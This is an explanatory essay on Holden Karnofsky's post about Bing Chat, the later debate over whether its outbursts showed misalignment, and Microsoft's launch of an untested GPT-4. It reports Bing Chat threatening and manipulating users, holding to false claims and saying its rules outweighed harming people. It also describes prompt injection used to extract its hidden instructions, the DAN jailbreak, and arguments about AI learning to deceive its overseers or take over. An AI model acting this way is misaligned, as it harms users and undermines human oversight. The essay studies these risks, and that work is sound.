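# Holden Karnofsky on Bing Chat and AI risk

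## The Bing Chat episode and Karnofsky's argument

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within about a week, some testers were publishing conversations in which it had insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. Holden Karnofsky at the time helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and wrote a blog called Cold Takes. On 28 February he published a post of about 600 words, *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (Karnofsky, 2023). He asked whether these were the first signs of the catastrophic dangers he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no".

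### Ten days in February

Microsoft (2023) launched the new Bing as a preview and described it as a "copilot for the web". At first, only a small group of testers could use the chat feature, which could search the web and hold long conversations on almost any subject. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, though neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would confirm this at the time.

Microsoft had placed hidden instructions before every conversation, in which it called the model by its internal code name, Sydney, and told it not to disclose that name. On 8 February a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to print the instructions by prompt injection, which means typing text that the model treats as new instructions. Marvin von Hagen did the same the next day and posted the result on Twitter. Five days later von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found the tweet,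 called him a potential threat and added that "my rules are more important than not harming you". The chatbot also gave another user a wrong answer about the release of the second *Avatar* film, then argued with the user and insisted that the year was still 2022.

The best-known conversation took place on the evening of Tuesday 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to the chatbot for two hours. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, admitted to pushing it. He brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive. About an hour in, it said that it was really Sydney and that it loved him. For much of the second hour, it kept returning to the subject and telling him that his marriage was unhappy.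 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose the next day that he did not know why the chatbot had done this, but suggested that the length and range of the conversation had contributed.

Microsoft's remedy followed the same reasoning. The company wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse" the model. On 17 February it capped conversations at five turns per session and fifty per day, a turn being one question and one reply, as OnMSFT reported in *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). By Microsoft's figures, only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to fifty messages or more, so the cap made little difference to most users, though many of the others were furious. Microsoft also made the program end the conversation when users asked about its feelings. The company soon relaxed the limits, first to six turns per session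 and sixty per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and eventually to thirty per session.

### How developers make a chatbot

Karnofsky's argument is based on how such systems are trained. A language model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds it a huge quantity of text, hides the next word each time, and has the network assign a probability to every word that might fill the gap. If the network gave the correct word a probability of 2 per cent, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that this probability would have been slightly higher, then moves on to the next word. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or manners, so the network has to learn whatever improves its guesses from the text.

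The finished model writes by selecting a likely next word, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. A model with no further training will continue whatever text it receives, whether a recipe or a quarrel. A chatbot receives a transcript containing the hidden instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and, in Bing's case, search results. This transcript is its only memory of the conversation. After an hour of talk about secret desires, the next reply depends mostly on that talk, which at least fits Microsoft's remark about long sessions.

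Developers then usually train the model further. Fine-tuning repeats the word-guessing on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers patiently, until the model is likely to produce similar replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, people rate them, and training makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. Because human raters are slow, developers commonly train a second model to imitate their judgments and use it for most of the scoring.

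### Karnofsky's position

In February 2023 Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose concerns include human extinction caused by AI. He also had close ties to two leading AI companies. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in late 2020 and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed in a footnote to the Cold Takes essay *What AI companies can do today to help* that she held equity in both companies. The Bing Chat post has no such note. These interests did not all favor one company, since OpenAI supplied Bing's model and Anthropic competed with OpenAI, and the post criticizes the whole industry, but readers new to Karnofsky would not have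 learned of the interests from the post.

He wrote it after announcing a change in his own work. On 23 February, Karnofsky (2023) said in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that from 8 March he would explore working directly on AI safety, beginning with standards under which companies would agree not to build or release systems that failed a risk evaluation. One reader asked how he would handle his conflicts of interest, given that companies can shape self-regulation to look helpful and so keep governments from intervening.

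Open Philanthropy later changed his title to Director of AI Strategy. He left on 29 April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, as his colleague Alexander Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models.

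According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. Anthropic justified the new version mainly by arguing that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Karnofsky had treated the same competitive pressure as part of the danger in his Bing Chat post. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead where that would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who had not been at Anthropic when it made those commitments, argued for the change.

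### The "no" side

Karnofsky says at the start of the post that he had never used Bing Chat and was relying on tweets and articles. He refers readers to a list of examples that Mowshowitz compiled. His explanations of the chatbot's behaviour are therefore guesses, as he acknowledges.

Karnofsky began with the reasons for calm. His best guess was that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", and had not developed goals of its own through "ambitious, trial-and-error based development". As he understood its training, there was probably little room for such goals to develop. He added in brackets that acting out a story could also be dangerous, but did not say how.

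He next asked why Bing Chat was so much stranger than ChatGPT, and cited a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft's chatbot may have had less of the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative. If so, the fault "could be straightforward to fix". His last point on this side was that Bing Chat did not "even remotely" seem able to cause a global catastrophe. Roose had similarly observed that the chatbot could only talk about hacking and propaganda, not carry them out.

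The contrast between a story and a goal makes sense only in light of Karnofsky's earlier writing, above all the Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He used "aim" in a modest sense, in which the chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate because it chose moves according to whether they led towards it, without craving it. If developers train a far more capable system by asking it questions and rewarding the answers they judge to be good, it could earn rewards by following either of two rules. It could answer honestly, or it could work out what the judge will believe and answer accordingly. Both rules give the same answer when the judge is right, but the manipulative rule scores higher when the judge is wrong, so it has the advantage over a long training run. Having a panel of extra judges audit every hundredth answer does not remove the difficulty, because the system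 then earns its rewards by satisfying the panel.

Karnofsky then extended his argument from AI systems' answers to their plans. Evolution favoured humans who left more offspring, but humans came to pursue status and pleasure, and invented birth control. Similarly, a system rewarded for producing useful technology might come to aim at something that merely accompanied the reward during training, such as resources or the digital record of human approval. Karnofsky thought an unintended aim could put the system in conflict with people, because almost any ambitious aim is easier to reach for a system that nobody can switch off and that controls a great deal. He judged disaster more likely than not if developers built sufficiently powerful systems by these methods and took no specific countermeasures. He conceded that he found the step from unintended aims to a threat against all humanity less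 convincing than the rest of the essay.

Bing Chat fell outside this argument because Karnofsky was explaining how AI systems might develop "ambitious" aims. Predicting the next word counts as trial and error in his sense, but he also assumes that developers keep pushing their systems towards autonomy, creative planning and success in unfamiliar situations. Bing Chat had mostly learned to continue web pages, so it was unlikely to have such aims.

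Karnofsky doesn't address a tension between his two explanations. On Gwern's account, the politeness training that Bing Chat may have lacked is RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings. Karnofsky's essay describes this same process as favouring deception once systems become capable enough. So the easy fix for a rude chatbot uses the kind of training he feared most. The essay concerns systems far beyond any that existed in 2023, so the two explanations are consistent, but the tension explains why he could call the problem easy to fix and take so little comfort from the fix.

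### The "yes" side

Karnofsky then writes that companies are racing to build ever bigger "digital brains" with very little idea of what goes on inside them. He calls it central, and disturbing, that nobody had clearly explained why Bing Chat behaved as it did. He describes next-word training much as above and tells developers, "You just don't know what you just made." He argues that a developer can spend a fortune on training and get a system that is good or bad at mathematics, polite or hostile, or all of these depending on how a user talks to it, and can then only speculate about why.

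Karnofsky's argument depends very little on Bing Chat's hostility. A courteous Bing Chat would have come from the same process, and its makers would have understood its courtesy no better. Karnofsky therefore says that the chatbot "illustrates" his point, which is a weaker claim than saying it proves it.

Karnofsky was also badly placed to know how much Microsoft understood about the chatbot's behaviour. He could see from tweets and articles that no explanation had reached the public, but Microsoft could have had one and kept it private. Scott's admission to Roose is better evidence than anything in the post, because Scott was the executive in charge of the technology. Even he admitted only partial ignorance, since he had a rough account of what made the behaviour more likely (long conversations that drift away from facts). Karnofsky offered two plausible causes, but nobody understood the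 mechanism well enough to predict what the chatbot would do next.

Karnofsky says people can argue about whether present AI systems want, feel or aim for anything, but they do not know. He guesses that future systems will one day be able to defeat humanity if something directs them at that goal. He had defended this claim in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where "defeat" means that AI systems could kill, enslave or confine everyone. The argument does not require superhuman intelligence, because human-level systems could be run in very large numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that whoever built the first system with human-level abilities, in about 2036 in his example, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That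 would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, before the copies had earned any money to pay for more.

Karnofsky makes a separate argument about haste only at this point. If "attitudes and market dynamics" don't change, minds that powerful could also end up "rushed to customers" as companies compete for market share. He does not argue in detail that Microsoft launched Bing Chat too early, and he wrote before the press reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the launch. He concludes that the world seems to be on course for "a heck of a roll of the dice", which might end well.

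Karnofsky thought Bing Chat's outbursts probably did not reveal dangerous goals. He also said, with little hedging, that companies do not understand what they are building. A common summary says he called Bing Chat weak evidence of catastrophic risk and worried mainly about corporate recklessness. The phrase "weak evidence" appears nowhere in the post, and it blurs his two separate judgments. Haste makes the companies' ignorance more dangerous, but the ignorance would remain if every company slowed down and changed nothing else.

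Karnofsky ends the post with a bracketed prediction. He expected Bing Chat to become less weird, because changing an AI system's behaviour is straightforward, and he warned that this "might even provide false reassurance". He had explained why in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* Developers who catch a system deceiving them will train it not to, but it may learn only to avoid the kinds of deception that people notice. Visible accidents then become rarer while the underlying problem grows, and most observers relax. In his essay on AI companies, he likewise predicted that misbehaviour would probably receive "illusory" fixes. Microsoft had already changed Bing Chat's behaviour without changing the model. Its five-turn cap, which Karnofsky does not mention, reduced the strange conversations by ending them sooner.

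Readers of the copies on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites, raised no serious objection to the main argument. Much of the LessWrong thread turned to whether chatbots could be conscious. In the most pointed comment there, a reader who agreed with nearly everything asked what Karnofsky, after several years on OpenAI's board, could say about how the world had got onto this path. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter accepted that current language models posed no risk of global catastrophe but doubted this would hold for long once companies connected them to assistants that could send emails and make bookings.

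## What the conversations show about misalignment

Karnofsky worked from tweets and articles, as did nearly everyone who argued about Bing Chat that month. Testers published the conversations they found strangest, and many testers had provoked the chatbot first. These conversations show that Bing Chat could threaten people, but it is much harder to tell from them how often it did so or whether it had anything like a purpose in doing so.

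People disagreed partly over the word "misalignment". It can refer to a system's behaviour, when it does things its makers don't want, or to its aims, when it is working towards something they don't want. Hardly anyone denied that Bing Chat's behaviour was misaligned, but people disagreed about whether that behaviour was evidence about its aims.

### How testers got these conversations

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #1*, went through Roose's transcript step by step and thought Roose had handled the chatbot much as reporters handle human sources. Roose asked what its shadow self would do, and the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, which then vanished and was replaced by a stock refusal. He then asked what might "hypothetically" satisfy the shadow self and got a new list, which included spreading malware and deceiving users. When he pressed for worse, the chatbot turned hostile and asked him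 to end the conversation. He went back to friendly questions, told the chatbot he was its friend, and asked for a secret it had never told anyone. It said that it loved him, which was a fairly natural way for such a transcript to continue.

Roose had also asked for the names of junior employees on the project. The chatbot offered Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, whose first names are standard in computer science examples. It told a journalist at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft's staff through their webcams. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) pointed out that there was no evidence for this. So the chatbot often made things up about itself and its makers, which is a reason to distrust its statements about its wishes too.

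Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded Bing Chat threatening to blackmail and expose him, after which the threat disappeared from the screen. A separate filter that checked replies as they appeared is a likelier cause than an attempt by the chatbot to conceal what it had written.

Bing Chat sometimes behaved badly with little or no provocation. The user it told that the year was still 2022 had only asked where to see a film. It made its veiled threat to von Hagen after he asked what it knew and thought about him, so the length of a conversation can't be the whole explanation. In a LessWrong discussion of these cases, one person who had had only about four conversations with Bing Chat reported a suspicious, defensive reply to a harmless question about pictures made of text characters. Another had used it for a week and encountered that tone once.

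These reports don't show how often Bing Chat gave unwanted replies, and Microsoft did not publish a rate. Microsoft said that 71 per cent of the ratings testers gave to the AI-powered answers were positive, and that unwanted replies tended to come in sessions of fifteen or more questions. The share of positive ratings doesn't measure how often threats occurred, because a tester could approve of many answers and still receive a threat.

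### Hubinger's list and his "scary hypothesis"

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted the best-known collection of examples on LessWrong on 15 February, a day before Roose's article appeared, and later expanded it to eleven entries. He included only cases with screenshots. He admitted that he could not be certain all of them were real, but they shared quirks, such as heavy repetition, that he thought would be hard for a person to fake.

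The list opens with von Hagen and the *Avatar* dispute. In other entries, the chatbot told a user that it did not care whether they were dead or alive, begged for help when it found it could not recall earlier conversations, and called the inventor of a prompt injection attack its enemy. It claimed to remember a favourite user named Adam and summarised conversations they supposedly had at Halloween and Christmas, before Adam could have used it. It also called one user a liar and said they were not a real person, though Mowshowitz notes that this user had lied by claiming a false identity and superpowers.

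Hubinger included a case if the chatbot did something Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. This is misalignment of behaviour, and identifying it requires no theory about what was going on inside the model. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that a list based on this criterion should consist mostly of made-up sources, since those were surely the most common failure. Hubinger answered that ChatGPT made up sources too, but it was very hard to get ChatGPT to threaten anyone.

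That comparison is the best evidence in the collection, because provocation excuses a chatbot only if other chatbots react to it in the same way. Another commenter, who had seen a good deal of Bing Chat's output, said that none of the listed prompts would have drawn anything similar from ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude unless the user explicitly asked for an evil character. This is an informal judgment, since nobody in the discussion ran the same prompts through all three systems and counted the results, but it fits what ChatGPT users had found over the preceding months.

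Hubinger concluded only that Bing Chat's fine-tuning seemed surprisingly bad, and he did not know why. He then raised what he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat ran on a larger model than ChatGPT and that failures such as behaving like an agent with interests to defend are harder to remove from larger models. If so, the problem would grow as developers built bigger systems, and better fine-tuning might not keep up.

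He had some grounds for it. Microsoft had advertised the new model as "more powerful than ChatGPT", which suggested, but did not state, that it was larger. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an Anthropic paper that Hubinger co-wrote, had also found that larger models more often express a desire to acquire resources or to keep their goals unchanged. Mowshowitz objected that expressing such a desire is very different from acting on it. A commenter added that the paper had tested models only while they were playing an assistant character. Another said that Bing Chat did not fit the paper's finding that larger models tend to repeat the user's opinions back, since it argued with users about what year it was.

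### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth's more basic complaint was that language models often "hallucinate", meaning that they write fluent statements with no basis in fact, and he saw no reason to exempt their statements about themselves. If a model writes that its rules matter more than not harming someone, it won't necessarily harm anyone to protect those rules, and it may not even have any. In Wentworth's sense, text is misaligned only if it causes real harm or if the model shaped it to cause harm, whether or not the attempt worked. Most of Hubinger's examples sounded dangerous but did not meet that standard.

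Roose's second hour comes closest to meeting it, since what the chatbot wrote could have damaged a marriage. But the chatbot mostly repeated the same declarations. Someone trying to win Roose over would presumably have noticed that this was failing and tried another approach, so the repetition looks more like a loop than a strategy, though this is only an interpretation of one transcript.

A commenter proposed telling Bing Chat that the user had a psychiatric condition that would drive him to suicide if he read the name of the actor who starred in *Transformers*, then provoking it with talk of prompt injection. If the chatbot printed the name only after the provocation, that would suggest its hostility went beyond words. Another user tried roughly this in about five conversations. In most of them the chatbot sounded annoyed and ended the conversation, but it never printed the name. Five attempts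 are weak evidence, but the result is what Wentworth would have expected.

Fortune (2024) reported a case from a year later, in which a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot, Microsoft's later chatbot, to avoid emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Role-play can explain this. The first emoji might have been an accident if the model had a strong habit of adding them. But the transcript then showed an assistant ignoring a plea, and one plausible way to continue such a text is for the assistant to be cruel. If the user's claim had been true, the reply could still have done harm, even if the model had no plan to cause it.

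### What the replies added

Several people on LessWrong made a similar point. One agreed that the threats probably did not reflect any intention and would have bet fairly heavily on it. But this commenter knew of "no principled way" to tell hallucination from planning, and thought nobody else did either. Researchers understood too little of the computation inside these models to say confidently that the threats meant nothing.

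Another commenter imagined a future model, GPT-6, that could send requests to any website and that wrote to a user, "I'm thinking about ways to kill you." The model may at first only be playing a character, but it then continues from a transcript that includes the threat, and the next plausible step for that character might be a web request that advances the plot. Such a request could get the user killed even if the threat was not sincere.

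A third commenter gave a more concrete mechanism, using SayCan, a robot system in which a language model proposes steps and other software turns them into movements. A descendant of such a system would carry out the model's written plan, so a hallucinated plan to kill someone could lead to a killing. The commenter conceded that this danger would be easy to spot, since the plot would be in plain language and a second model could check for it. But running a second model on everything would roughly double the computation needed, and the check would become less reliable as the systems grew more capable.

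These replies supply the argument missing from Karnofsky's aside about the dangers of acting out a story. They don't refute Wentworth's objection as it applies to Bing Chat, which could search the web and write text but do little else. But they show that the role-play explanation is reassuring only while a system has few ways to act.

### Gwern's rival explanation

Karnofsky took his idea of an easy fix from Gwern's comment under Hubinger's post. Mowshowitz quoted the comment at length and thought it the most likely explanation. Gwern proposed that Bing Chat was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, and perhaps on old chatbot data, without RLHF. ChatGPT had been public for only about two and a half months, which Gwern thought was too short for Microsoft to build its own RLHF system, since such systems are complicated and unstable. He also doubted that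 OpenAI would have shared its own. Fine-tuning on dialogues is easier, so an engineer with a deadline would choose it.

Fine-tuning on dialogues and RLHF should produce different chatbots. A model fine-tuned on dialogues can still imitate every kind of person who writes online, so if an exchange starts to resemble a lovers' quarrel, the model will probably continue it as one. RLHF makes this less likely because raters do not prefer quarrelsome replies.

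Bing Chat often wrote long runs of sentences with the same opening and a small change at the end. This is common in language models without RLHF, so a lack of that training would explain it. Once a model has written the same sentence pattern twice, it assigns a higher probability to a third use, because repetitive text tends to stay repetitive. Human raters dislike the repetition, so RLHF trains it out.

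Long conversations got worse for a related reason. A model that learns by imitation has mostly seen sensible dialogues, so one odd reply takes the transcript slightly outside its training data. That makes the next reply more likely to be odd, and the errors build up. Gwern observed that ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after a lapse, whereas Bing Chat strayed further from it. Microsoft's cap on turns fits this account, since it stops the errors from accumulating but does not make the first one rarer.

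Live search results gave Bing Chat a feedback loop that no widely used chatbot had had before. Bing quickly indexed popular tweets and articles, so when a user asked about Sydney, the program could insert descriptions of Sydney's worst behaviour into the transcript. The model would then continue a text in which Sydney was known to be vindictive. The more shocking the conversation, the more widely people shared it and the more easily the search engine found it. But this can't be how the behaviour began, because Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, lists a complaint about a misbehaving "Sidney" that a user in India posted on 23 November 2022, months before the publicity and a week before ChatGPT came out.

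On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft corporate vice president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed one part of Gwern's hypothesis, that the new Bing ran on GPT-4 (Windows Central, *GPT-4 was just announced*). Microsoft added that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of the model (Virtualization Review, *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'*, 2023). Microsoft said it had "customized" the model for search but did not say whether that included RLHF.

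Gwern later added a note that a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed", which goes further than Microsoft's statement. The remaining evidence is indirect. Microsoft's fullest public description of the chatbot's training did not mention RLHF, and the press later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more. Both facts are consistent with Gwern's account, but also with a model that had received some RLHF and needed more.

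The March announcement didn't settle the disagreement between Gwern and Hubinger either, because both had supposed that Bing Chat used a newer and more powerful model than ChatGPT. Hubinger thought the usual training had failed to control the model, while Gwern thought Microsoft had left that training out. OpenAI's own version of GPT-4, which had been through RLHF, did not become known for threatening its users. This supports Gwern's explanation, at least for models of that size.

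Jacob Pfau, another commenter, suggested a third possibility, that Microsoft might have trained the chatbot to resist manipulation, such as prompt injection and false corrections, and it might have learned to resist honest corrections too. The *Avatar* argument would then be an example of this. Such a habit would be more than imitating a story, but far narrower than the ambitious aims Karnofsky feared. Pfau also acknowledged that the model might have copied stubborn people, in which case Wentworth's distinction between words and intentions would matter much more.

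### Hilton and Leahy

Benjamin Hilton took a view close to Karnofsky's in *What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, written for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. He accepted that Bing Chat did things its designers did not want but, like Karnofsky, thought the catastrophic danger comes from systems with a coherent goal and plans for reaching it. He thought Bing Chat was unlikely to have such a goal, because poor training better explained its behaviour. Hilton disclosed that his brother had worked for OpenAI.

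He pointed out that the chatbot had partly learned many behaviors. It ended even its worst threats with smiling emojis, kept up a more or less consistent personality, and often refused to discuss racist or otherwise harmful topics. Hilton mentioned the theory that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but he also thought too little data, bad data or a worse version of the method could have had the same result.

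Hilton concluded that Bing Chat was not a misalignment failure. His disagreement with Hubinger is mostly about vocabulary, because Hilton used "misalignment" only for a system's aims and Hubinger applied it to behaviour. Hilton's case is weaker on a point he raised in a footnote, where he said he was not sure what "having goals" means. He therefore could not be sure that Bing Chat had none. He took this vagueness as a reason to doubt the general argument that goal-directed systems will seek power, but it also makes his verdict on Bing Chat less reassuring.

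Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, was much more alarmed. He told Time that Sydney was a "warning shot" and that Bing Chat "is the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". He was forecasting danger from Bing Chat's successors, which companies were racing to make more capable and connect to the internet. He didn't call the chatbot malevolent, and thought good and evil were the wrong concepts for something so alien. Both he and Hilton could have been right, since Hilton was judging the chatbot as it was in February 2023.

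Leahy also argued that reinforcement learning only puts a smiling mask on an alien system, and that an unexpected prompt can knock the mask off. If Gwern was right, Bing Chat never had this training, so it is poor evidence for Leahy's claim. Time's other example, ChatGPT, is better evidence because it had been through RLHF. Its users had found that a prompt known as DAN, for "Do Anything Now", could get it to break OpenAI's rules. Gwern also thought such tricks had already exposed the limits of RLHF.

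### How far a threat should change anyone's mind

A small calculation, using illustrative numbers that are not Karnofsky's, makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose that, before seeing any conversations, someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Bing Chat has trained goals and a 95 per cent chance that it is only role-playing. Suppose also that the chance of testers reporting threats like these is 60 per cent if it has trained goals and 50 per cent if it is role-playing.

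In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such chatbots, 50 have trained goals, and 30 of those make threats. The other 950 are role-playing, and 475 of those make threats. Of the 505 that threaten people, 30 have trained goals, which is about 5.9 per cent. The threats are frightening to read, but they raise the estimate by less than one percentage point because a role-playing chatbot is almost as likely to make them as one with trained goals.

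Starting above 5 per cent would not make the conversations any more informative. Someone who began at 30 per cent would end at about 34. The most important assumption is the 0.5, and Wentworth and one of his opponents argued over essentially this number. The opponent said that people who don't intend to kill you very rarely say that they do, so such a statement must be strong evidence. Wentworth replied that the relevant comparison was with an actor playing a villain, who says it all the time.

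The critic's best argument for a lower probability that role-play would lead to such threats is ChatGPT, which also continued text but hardly ever threatened anyone. If that probability were only 0.05, an average of 47.5 of the 950 role-players would make threats, and the chance of trained goals would rise to about 39 per cent. Gwern's hypothesis supports a higher probability. ChatGPT had been through RLHF, and a role-player without it could be expected to make threats quite often when faced with hostile users and news reports of its own misconduct. The right probability therefore depends on how Microsoft trained the model, and Microsoft had not published enough for outsiders to know.

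The way people collected the conversations weakens the evidence further. So many testers were trying to unsettle the chatbot that, under either explanation, somebody was likely to obtain a threat and publish it, so both probabilities should perhaps be close to 1. Hubinger's eleven examples are also not independent evidence, because they all came from the same model with the same training. If role-play produced the first threat, we should expect it to produce more. Treating the examples as independent would multiply the odds by 1.2 (0.6 divided by 0.5) eleven times, raising a probability of 5 per cent to about 28 per cent.

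## What the launch shows about AI companies

Microsoft could have released Bing Chat too early even if the chatbot had no aims. Karnofsky addressed the worry about early release in one conditional sentence about market pressure. He could hardly have documented it, because most of the evidence came out later, from journalists, former OpenAI employees and a lawsuit. That evidence concerns two events that are easy to confuse. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot on Bing users in India, and in February 2023 it launched the Bing Chat preview. Critics accuse Microsoft of skipping a safety review before the India test and of ignoring a warning before the launch.

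### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude chatbot in Bing. Willison noted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) that it was obsessed with an imaginary battle between its creator and "Sophia", and that it told the user, "I do not care or respect your feedback". Matsakis reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (2023) that it told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another person on the forum wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

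On 19 February 2023, at the height of the scandal, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. He may well have believed what he first wrote, since the representative's confusion suggests that the complaints never reached the engineers. That would still be awkward for Microsoft, whose main defence of the launch was that it needed to learn from users.

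The forum posts don't show which model these people were talking to. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". If the rude chatbot was one of those, Microsoft had only missed some users' complaints. If it was an early GPT-4, Microsoft also had a duty to get the model approved first. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021.

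Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, made the accusation in June 2024 in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald also carried. His account was entirely second-hand. He said some OpenAI employees believed that the Bing test in India used the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

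Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. It isn't clear which body Shaw meant, because Microsoft traces the board's own processes back to 2021. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, defended the company's safety record in general terms and did not mention India in the comments quoted in the article.

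Later reporting went against Shaw. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had indeed tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. OpenAI's own directors did not hear about it from Sam Altman, the chief executive. One of them learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. (Karnofsky had left that board in 2021.)

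In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz identified the director as Tasha McCauley in a New Yorker investigation. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee takes McCauley aside and asks whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". The passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT and the Journal calls it GPT-4, but the two accounts otherwise agree.

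Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. It also reports that after the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If so, Shaw's denial two years earlier was false, and the central charge is no longer in dispute. The user who complained on 23 November was likely talking to GPT-4, but this has not been established.

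There is no sign that the test seriously harmed anyone in India, and an early GPT-4 in a search engine was not going to cause a catastrophe. This does not excuse Microsoft for skipping the review, which was how the companies were meant to find out whether a model was safe. A developer that skips the review because it has already decided a model is safe has no real review, and it could make the same decision about a dangerous model. Karnofsky likewise used Bing Chat as a harmless example of habits he expected companies to bring to more powerful systems.

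One breach doesn't establish a pattern, but there are other allegations. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central also describes a Slack message in which Altman seemed to say that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the joint safety board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed this.

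Some of this came up again in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that jurors watched parts of a video deposition in which McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that while she was there, the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team. Musk's side chose these witnesses to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so they are not a fair sample of its staff. But they were under oath, and McCauley's complaint is consistent with what two sets of reporters had already published about India.

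### Racing Google

The case against the February launch is different, because Microsoft says it did carry out a review. Brad Smith, its president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the possible harms together and built new ways to measure them. Critics say Microsoft knew enough to wait but was in too much of a hurry.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was open about the hurry. In an interview with The Verge at the launch, he said he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. The remark shows that Nadella enjoyed the race, as a challenger to a near-monopoly in search might, but it isn't evidence that anyone cut a test short to win.

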